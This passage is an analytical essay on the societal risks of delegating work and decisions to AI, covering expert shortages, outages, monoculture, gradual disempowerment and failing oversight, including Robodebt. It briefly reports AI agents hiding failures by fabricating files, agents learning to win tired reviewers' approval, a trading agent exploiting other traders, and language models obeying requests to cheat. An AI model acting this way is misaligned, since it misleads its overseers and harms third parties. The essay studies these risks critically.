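Lovett worries mainly that firms will stop producing experts. He starts from the economist Gary Becker's distinction between skills useful to one employer and skills a worker can take anywhere. A firm that trains a junior analyst in general skills pays the whole cost, but a competitor can hire her away as soon as she becomes good. Firms therefore have a reason to train too few people.

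They trained many people anyway, and Lovett thinks this was largely an accident. Firms hired juniors because somebody had to do the simple work, and the juniors became experts in the process. Once AI does the simple work, a firm can drop its junior posts and plan to hire experienced people from elsewhere. As with the accounting firms that stopped training juniors, this works only while enough other firms continue to train people.

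The shortage would take a long time to appear. In a profession of 100,000, with 2,500 people joining each year and staying for forty years, a lasting 16% drop in recruitment would shrink the workforce by only 2% after five years and 8% after twenty. Lovett estimates that posts cut from 2023 onwards would reduce the supply of experienced workers between 2030 and 2045.

He calls this shortage a prediction, not an observation, and does not expect it everywhere. He thinks software, finance and legal research are most exposed, because firms can easily split the work into tasks for AI and regulators demand less supervised practice than in medicine. Nurses and builders still learn largely by doing physical work that AI doesn't take over.

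The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use records from a large American payroll company. Lovett reports that in their 2025 results, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, even after they controlled for events that affected whole firms. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the economists put the gap for the youngest group at 19%.

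This pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing juniors, but Lovett overstates it when he writes that the 16% represents positions that no longer exist. The 16% is a decline for young workers relative to others. It can arise when employers create junior posts more slowly, and it doesn't measure how many posts they abolished.

Remote work is a competing explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and novices learn less from colleagues when they work from home. Firms with remote staff may therefore have started to prefer experienced people regardless of what AI could do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that the pattern remained when they left out jobs suited to remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and firms that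 want to cut costs often begin by hiring fewer beginners. In Denmark, a study that Lovett cites found no effect of AI on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years.

A profession that trains too few beginners will run short of experts, whatever the cause. But if firms hire fewer beginners because of remote work, for example, the shortage is not a harm from delegation, and limiting the use of AI would not fix it.

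A smaller intake also does not necessarily mean a shortage. If each expert can do more with AI, a profession of 92,000 may serve the public as well as one of 100,000 did. A profession could also hire as many juniors as before and still run short of experts if they learn less on the job. Payroll records would not show this, since a junior analyst who works out a company's value herself draws the same salary as one who pastes in the AI's answer.

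## Dependence on systems people cannot control

A profession can run short of experts for years without anyone suffering, as long as its software keeps working. The more people have come to depend on that software, the more they suffer when it stops or changes in a way they dislike.

People depend on a system when withdrawing it would do more harm than they or their society could readily bear. People can use a system often without depending on it. Someone who reads the news in the same app every morning would open another if it closed down. People can also depend on a system they don't trust. A commuter may have no faith in the only railway line to the city and still lose her job if it shuts. Dependence also differs from addiction, since an addicted gambler would probably be better off if the casino closed.

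*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a narrower condition, enfeeblement, in which people come to rely on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Losing a skill can make people dependent, but they can also become dependent while keeping their skills. A bank's clerks may all know how to calculate interest, but they can't replace its computers if it has ten million accounts.

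Dependence on a system people cannot control has three parts:

- no substitute, because nothing else can do the job in the time available;
- a high cost of reversal, because going back to the earlier way of working would be slow or expensive;
- no say over how the system changes.

How much people would lose if an automated system became unavailable depends on whether they have a substitute and how hard it would be to return to the old way of making decisions. Having no say over the system doesn't make that loss larger, but it means somebody else decides when it happens. The system's owner can also impose changes that people would refuse if they could easily leave.

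### Electricity, satellite navigation and triage

A city has no substitute for electricity, and going back to gaslight and steam would take decades and ruin most of its residents. When the grid failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, trains and card payments stopped.

People seldom call their dependence on electricity a harm, because its benefits far outweigh the damage from blackouts. They also have some say over the supply, since regulators supervise the grid and no supplier can suddenly change the electricity it delivers. Hospitals keep backup generators. And a city that depends on electricity has not delegated decisions such as who gets a loan or a hospital bed. Dependence seems to be harmful only when the loss of security outweighs the other benefits, or when someone can exploit it.

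Some users depend on satellite navigation more than others. A tourist who follows an app depends on it only lightly, because he could buy a map. Phone networks depend on it more heavily, because many of them take the exact time from the satellites. The United States runs the best-known system, GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Foreign users had no say in that decision. Europe, Russia and China now run their own systems, and most phones can use several, so users have a substitute unless someone jams all the signals at once.

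Suppose 20 patients an hour arrive at a hospital's emergency department, and an AI system decides whom the doctors see first. In the system's first year, the nurses who used to sort the patients still work there, so they can take over when the software fails. Five years later, the hospital has cut most of their posts, and the remaining staff can sort only 8 patients an hour. A ten-hour failure now leaves 120 patients unsorted. Hiring and training new nurses would take many months. The supplier also replaces the model every few months, and each version may rank chest pain a little differently. The hospital can't refuse an update without losing technical support.

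This hospital's dependence has all three parts. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere if only one hospital is in this position, but not if every hospital in the region has bought the same software and cut the same posts. The region is then in the same position as the country with too few endoscopists.

### How dependence deepens

The hospital became dependent through a series of budget decisions, and probably nobody described any of them as giving up a fallback. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes the general argument that managers who treat labour purely as a cost overlook that trained staff can also understand, repair and improve an institution's systems. Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure to automate, because governments can portray a slower pace as weakness. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much of this capacity any institution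 has lost.

Dependence on a system also deepens when other services start using its output. Suppose the hospital's bed-allocation software and the region's ambulance dispatchers start using the triage scores. Switching off the triage system would then disrupt three services instead of one, although the system itself hasn't changed.

A substitute is harder to find when there are few suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used hiring algorithms from a single supplier, HireVue.

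Organisations can also lose control when their AI agents deal with agents that belong to other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. An organisation can control every agent in a system it runs alone. In a marketplace it shares with others, it has to agree on rules with them. On the open internet, its agents interact with unknown parties' agents on infrastructure that no central authority governs. Failures can then arise from interactions that no single organisation can control.

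### Two outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the rules its software uses to detect attacks on computers. The software receives such updates regularly, but these rules referred to a 21st piece of input when it expected only 20. This made Windows crash, often again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

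CrowdStrike's customers had delegated the small decision of when to install new detection rules. This made sense because attackers move quickly, but customers also had no choice. They could delay new versions of the main program, but not the rule files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

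A passenger who missed a wedding because of the outage suffered an individual harm. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated that the outage cost it about $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion directly. Together these losses are a collective harm, and money can compensate for much of it.

A separate harm is the loss of society's ability to function when its usual systems fail. During the outage on 19 July, many doctors' surgeries in England could not open their patient records and went back to pen and paper. Delta, whose crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the changes, recovered well after other large American airlines. The same file had hit all these organisations, and they coped differently at least partly because some were better able to work without their usual systems. Those that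 coped badly had lost this ability before the outage or had never built it, and compensating passengers does not restore it.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 shows how hard it can be for people to know which systems they depend on. Two automated processes that maintained an internal address book interfered with each other and left the entry for a widely used database blank. Engineers had to correct the error because the automation could not. They restored the database within about three hours, but related services took most of the day to recover. The fault was in Virginia, yet Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks had trouble. Someone who kept accounts at two banks as a precaution might have found that both relied on the same data centres.

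Neither case proves that organisations should run everything themselves. A firm with its own servers also has outages, perhaps more of them, but they do not coincide with everyone else's. As with the shared benefits system, sharing servers can lower the average risk while making the worst failures much more severe. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) similarly argues that AI could make fewer errors than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents when many connected systems depend on it. Amazon also still employed engineers who could find and fix the fault.

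### A better algorithm and worse decisions

Monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems that make the same errors. It can cause harm even when no system malfunctions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same, more accurate algorithm.

In an invented example, three people apply for work at two firms. Two of the applicants are good, and each would be worth 10 to a firm. The third is unsuitable and would be worth 0. Each firm hires one person, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The recruiters judge independently, but firms that use the algorithm get the same list.

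| Position of the unsuitable applicant | Recruiter's ranking | Algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 40% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, since it ranks the unsuitable applicant first only half as often. The next table shows the average value of the person a firm hires, before the coin toss.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
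|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.3 | 7.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 7.5 on average, less than the 7.6 they would get with two recruiters. The result for the firm that chooses first rises from 8 to 9, while the result for the firm that chooses second falls from 7.2 to 6, because it has to take the second name on the list the first firm used. With its own recruiter, the second firm would get a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

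Using one standard model of imperfect rankings, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for recruiters of any quality, there is a somewhat better algorithm that leaves two firms worse off if both use it. They compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. But a much better algorithm improves decisions even when every firm uses it, and in another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the loss is about 4%.

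The earlier paper, co-written by Jon Kleinberg, left open how large the loss could get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) give a limit in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. If no applicant has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one, firms that choose for themselves always achieve at least half of the best possible total value. They find this reassuring, and it does rule out a complete collapse in quality, but an economy whose hires were only half as good as they could be would be in serious trouble. The guarantee also does not hold if rankings are badly biased.

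### Being turned away everywhere

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, examines how monoculture affects applicants. An employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does limited damage because the person can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same arbitrary reason can shut that person out of a whole field.

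Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this argument fails for hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. When firms do share one, the first firm hires its top choice and the next firm can hire the runner-up. With three applicants, two jobs and random rankings, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of remaining jobless under either arrangement. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from only one algorithm.

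This reply is strongest when rejecting one person means accepting another. It is weaker for loans or insurance, since a bank that turns down one borrower need not accept another. It also barely covers who loses over time. If employers use the same ranking year after year, the same people may remain at the bottom, whereas different rankings would be more likely to spread the rejections among different people.

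Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games from one supplier, pymetrics, whose algorithms used the results to recommend or reject them. Of those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% for all ten. If each application had independently carried the average 42% risk of rejection, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but a more careful analysis also found more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce.

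Some of the overlap comes from how the screening was set up. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and the supplier reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications. But when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, at least one model recommended each of them, including those who had been rejected.

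They contrast this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, in which rejections looked independent. But such studies usually invent applicants with fairly similar qualifications. Real applicants differ more, so even human recruiters would probably have agreed about some of them. The newer study's data also come from a single supplier, and most people applied only once.

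### Different models with the same mistakes

Systems bought from different suppliers may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger comparison and 60% in the smaller. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed, even if different companies had built them.

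Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a standard. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still tended to fail together more often than expected. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), the average was 0.17 for pairs whose texts had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for pairs whose texts had the least similar.

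The most capable models may be the least independent in their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two answers is better, reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one that its developer had published for download. The leading models differed less clearly from the rest on a second data set, about safety.

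Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm could preserve variety by combining many different ones, though they doubt that this is practical. Shared errors make this approach harder. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

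Voting among models works better in some fields. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models can beat specialised systems for checking reasoning step by step. It examined six cases in which four models all gave the same answer and the marking scheme counted it as wrong. Two of those answers were right but in a different format. In another case, the models gave energy per mole when the scheme required it per gram.

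Models that make similar errors do not necessarily cause harm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview, compared with well under 1% if the firms had chosen independently. But when each firm had one job to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants could choose among several offers. The firms did best with the latest models, whose accuracy made up for their similar errors.

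### Gradual disempowerment

So far, dependence has meant reliance on a particular system or supplier. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if a whole society delegated most of its work and decisions to AI. They argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future without any sudden failure and without any AI system trying to seize power. The argument has four premises:

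1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI can remove that need by doing the work better and more cheaply.
3. As the need shrinks, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.
4. Losses in each of these areas speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer reverse them.

Kulveit and colleagues support the premise that institutions need people by pointing out that about 60% of American national income pays for labour and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people earn money and spend it. A government that relies on taxes from wages also has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

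Oil-rich states offer a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes on wages. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that laws and habits can sustain an institution after a financial reason for it weakens. But Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and engineers. Kulveit and colleagues note that nobody has seen a society that does not need people's work, so it is hard to know how much institutions depend on that need.

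### Whether AI will remove the need for people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the second premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use fully because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to suit it. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and they expect more and more people to have jobs directing and supervising it. Institutions would then still need people, though for different tasks.

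Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may be able to do those too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, identifies this as a major point of dispute between people who expect AI to take over tasks within jobs and people who expect it to replace workers.

Evidence from 2026 does not show that the need has gone. The August payroll update found no widespread displacement, although young workers in exposed occupations had fallen further behind. Reid and colleagues report that agents have improved rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering, where a computer can check the results. Agents struggle more in law and long-term planning, where checking is difficult. This rapid progress does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt technology slowly, but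 it gives institutions stronger reasons to reorganise.

The two sides also disagree about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human supervision to lose to faster rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business, because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Each could be right about different harms, since a company will pay for its cars' crashes but mostly won't pay for helping to weaken a country's ability to manage without automated systems.

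### Voting, ownership and exit

Even if AI removed the need for human work, people might keep their influence by other means, such as voting. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and could use AI to influence what they think. But voters who notice this early can still tax those profits and restrict those uses, though only if elections change what officials and systems do.

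People could also keep control through ownership. If they own the AI companies, they receive the profits and decide how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich through investments or a basic income while their share of economic decisions shrinks, which they call relative disempowerment. They fear an economy that eventually devotes nearly all its resources to computing projects that serve no human purpose. But somebody would have to pay for these projects, and human owners could refuse. The scenario could therefore happen only if owners lost practical control of their property, perhaps because AI systems work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

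It seems easier to imagine a few owners keeping control while everyone else loses it. In that case humanity would still direct its future, but most people would have no say in it.

Being able to leave an automated system protects people only while there are alternatives. A customer who dislikes an automated bank can switch only if some other bank still has human staff. A hospital can avoid unwanted updates by running its own copy of a published model, although it then has to maintain the model itself. Those who leave early also make it easier for others to leave, because they keep alternative suppliers in business.

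Influence over culture is harder to assess. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that the first competition will be between people working alone and people working with AI. If those working with AI win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, culture could drift away from those values while people still do much of the work. The study also warns against treating all deference to AI as a problem, since a patient who follows good advice about a rash has not lost control of her life.

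### Whether the losses would reinforce each other

In their fourth premise, Kulveit and colleagues argue that separate losses could combine into a catastrophe. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Bales likewise argues that several harms from AI could together be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out the benefits that might offset the harms.

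The interactions could also counteract the problem. People who lose their jobs may vote for redistribution, and a serious outage may persuade a government to pay for a fallback. Some of CrowdStrike's customers gained more control after its 2024 failure. The argument holds only if the reinforcing effects stay stronger than these corrections for a long time, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the strength of either.

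*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points to a further assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is open to doubt because AI development needs chip factories, power stations, investors and functioning governments. If delegation damaged these institutions badly enough, it might slow the progress on which the scenarios depend. The slowdown would give some protection against permanent disempowerment, but only after serious damage to the institutions.

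*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A region that could train new triage nurses within a few years would depend on its software until then, but its people would not be permanently disempowered.

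## Weakened collective oversight

If every hospital in a region depends on the same triage software, doctors and patients can still press for changes, as long as someone notices when the software ranks patients badly. This requires collective oversight, which is the ability of organisations, courts, legislatures, the press and the public to see, question and change how decisions are made.

Three groups share oversight of automated decisions. Reviewers, such as triage nurses, check what a system produces. The organisation that uses the system answers for the results. Public bodies such as courts, parliaments and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against government) can question the organisation and make it change its practices, often after journalists have reported a problem.

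When reviewers fail, the organisation may not find out, and then the public bodies won't either. Suppose software decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 1,000 wrong. Alert reviewers who catch 60% of the errors will overturn 600 decisions, and their manager will ask what is wrong with the software. Tired reviewers who catch 5% will overturn only 50. The software will then look excellent to the manager, because alert reviewers would also overturn about 50 decisions if it had made only 83 errors. If a parliamentary committee asks, she can truthfully say that staff reviewed every decision and confirmed 99.95% of them. Nobody will discover the other 950 errors unless the claimants complain.

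### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias can lead a clerk to refuse a valid claim because the software recommended refusal, or to miss a fraudulent one because no warning appeared. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias, anchoring, in which people who see a system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

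It is less clear that people trust machines more than they trust each other. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) distinguishes automation bias from selective adherence, in which people follow a system's advice only when it confirms their preconceptions. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both in the Netherlands. Their participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype, but civil servants who took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits did not. Officials may still fail to check advice properly, because they may trust human experts too much as well, and software gives far more advice than any expert could.

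AI agents add a further problem, approval fatigue, because many of them need the user's permission before they take certain actions. If a user gets 200 requests a day and one in 5,000 would do serious damage, on average he will approve harmless requests for five working weeks before he meets a dangerous one, and by then he has probably stopped reading them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is also trying to get his own work done with the agent, so he has a reason to approve requests quickly.

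*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, suggests that users may also fail to check an agent trained on their own habits because its choices feel like their own. Its example is an investor whose trading agent has begun to exploit less-informed traders. She could see the trades, but they resemble her usual strategy and the returns are good, so nothing prompts her to look closely. The draft proposes ways to test this idea but reports no results.

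### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually destroys the abilities it requires. The steps of their argument have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| People must supervise agents at work, because advance tests cannot cover everything an agent might do | Reasoning from how agents work, and reported failures |
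| Supervisors often accept wrong output | Experiments and other studies |
| Supervising agents is tedious, and attention fades | Largely self-report |
| Long use of AI weakens the skills that supervision needs | Experiments and other studies, mostly of other tasks |
| Agents trained on tired users' approval get better at winning it | Reasoning, without a direct test |

In the studies of overreliance, some users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents used similar shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

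The evidence that attention fades comes largely from developers' accounts of their own work. One complained of having to "babysit the outputs". Such accounts are a good reason to investigate, but people who find a job tedious are probably more likely to write about it than those who don't.

The evidence on skill has a different weakness, since it mostly concerns people who let AI do a task, not people who supervised the AI. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. We can't infer from this whether they had become worse at judging essays. Studies of doctors and programmers have had mixed results.

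The last step Mitchell and colleagues describe is what they call a potential feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent to produce plans that users approve. Tired users approve vague plans that alert users would reject, as long as the plans are short and sound confident. Training on these approvals then rewards short, confident plans, which users approve even faster. Parts of this loop have some support, since people prefer models that flatter them, and agents in tests have hidden their failures, for instance by fabricating files.

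Their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", goes further than the evidence. They describe no experiment that followed people who supervised agents for months. A fair test would randomly assign some people to supervise agents and others to do the same work themselves, then compare how many planted errors each group caught.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are for developers. An agent can ask users to record their own judgement before it shows them a recommendation, which prevents anchoring. It can also group related actions for users to review together. In the example of approval fatigue, 200 requests a day at ten seconds each take 33 minutes. If the agent combined them into ten batches, the user could spend more than three minutes on each batch in the same total time. Developers can also limit what an agent may do without permission,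 and let software check whatever requires no judgement.

Employers can schedule breaks, move staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They can bar anyone who profits from an agent's output from approving it. They can also plant known errors, which researchers call canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. If the reviewers in the benefits office caught only 5% of the planted errors, and those errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones, their manager would know that 50 overturned decisions meant about 1,000 mistakes, not 83.

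Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge their staff, and that staff might learn to score well without reviewing any better. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A developer competing for customers therefore has a reason to leave such safeguards out.

Some people think that users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt to them. The argument about speed is persuasive for now, but it would not be if agents changed more slowly.

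Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and that users rarely study them closely.

A final objection is that supervision might become unnecessary once developers have trained agents to do reliably what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human ratings passes on the raters' weaknesses. It is harder to dismiss the more modest objection that as errors become rarer, each hour of human review prevents less harm and may eventually not be worth the cost. Reviewers are also most likely to miss errors that are rare.

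### When human review gives false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued more broadly against relying on human reviewers. He examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can respond to doubts about an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, instead of defending the algorithm on its merits. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that human.

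Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine this case and reject it before the agency adopts the system. His proposal puts the burden on the agency instead of the clerk, but it would be slow, and many agencies have probably never measured how well their reviewers do.

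Even a weak review can help some people. The tired reviewers in the benefits office still corrected 50 wrong decisions. The danger Green describes arises if parliament stops asking questions because of the 99.95% figure.

### Who answers for a decision

An organisation can correct itself only if somebody in it is responsible for what its systems do. When many people shape a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it, which is known as the problem of many hands. Delegating decisions to automated systems makes this problem worse because suppliers and developers also shape the decisions.

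In a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem from that of many hands, in which several people may each bear part of the blame. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. When a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so it may cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

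The gap in responsibility looks narrower if we also consider the decision to use the software. A hospital that installs unpredictable software has made a choice it can defend or regret, even if nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake. It can also owe compensation without being to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure he had little control over. The operator shields the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The clerk who had sixty files on his desk when he confirmed the cleaner's refusal could easily end up in this position. If the office disciplined him, the matter would seem closed, but the faulty income rule would stay in the software.

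### Cheating with a dial

Delegation can also tempt people to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 Americans watch ten rolls of a die. Participants earned as many cents as the number reported for each roll, so reporting a six every time earned 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it, or setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

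| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a choice of training data | about 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A participant who cheats through explicit rules has to write "if the die shows 2, report 6", while one who uses the dial only has to turn it toward profit.

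The categories are not perfectly comparable, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Participants who set it even one notch away counted as cheating. But the main result also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead. The sums were tiny, and the experiment can't show how managers behave when their jobs are at stake.

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Across this experiment and another about declaring income for tax, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while four language models complied with roughly 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban to the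 end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most, and general reminders about honesty had much less effect on most models. Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates may be different today.

An organisation that replaces clerks with software loses some people who would have refused a dishonest order. It may also find it harder to prove that anyone gave such an order, if the only evidence left is a software setting that prioritises profit. However, Köbis and colleagues mention that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people.

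Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found a benefit in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated to other humans tended to choose those who would give away the least, so people use human delegates as well as machines to avoid being generous.

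### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, reviewers, organisations and public bodies all failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) spent ten months investigating how the government came to unlawfully demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. For years the department that paid benefits had compared these figures with what recipients had declared. It selected about 20,000 suspicious files a year, and an officer examined each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, got detailed pay records from the employer.

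In 2015 the government adopted a plan to process 866,857 past discrepancies with as little human involvement as possible. The plan was part of a package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. A letter told recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not, or if they only confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the income evenly over the period the employer had given.

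Suppose a student earned $13,000 between July and December, at $1,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly declared no income for those months. The system averaged the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, so she appeared to have earned $500 in each, and it treated part of her benefits as a debt.

The department had evidence that averaging was unreliable. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated this way differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Only about 40% of recipients made contact during the 2015 pilots, so officials could expect the system to use averaging for most people. Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online. Recipients had to account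 for income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

### How the checks failed

In 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

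By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. The policy department gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and at first withheld the one from 2014. When he pressed for it, officials falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. In April he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee, which made it harder for them to expose the problem he had missed.

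Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several won because averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling in that recipient's case but kept using averaging in others. It did not appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so few outsiders knew of them. In August 2018 a law firm sent the government a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case.

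These remedies helped the people who used them but left the unlawful rule in place. A lawyer who looked only at successful claimants would have concluded that the appeals system was working.

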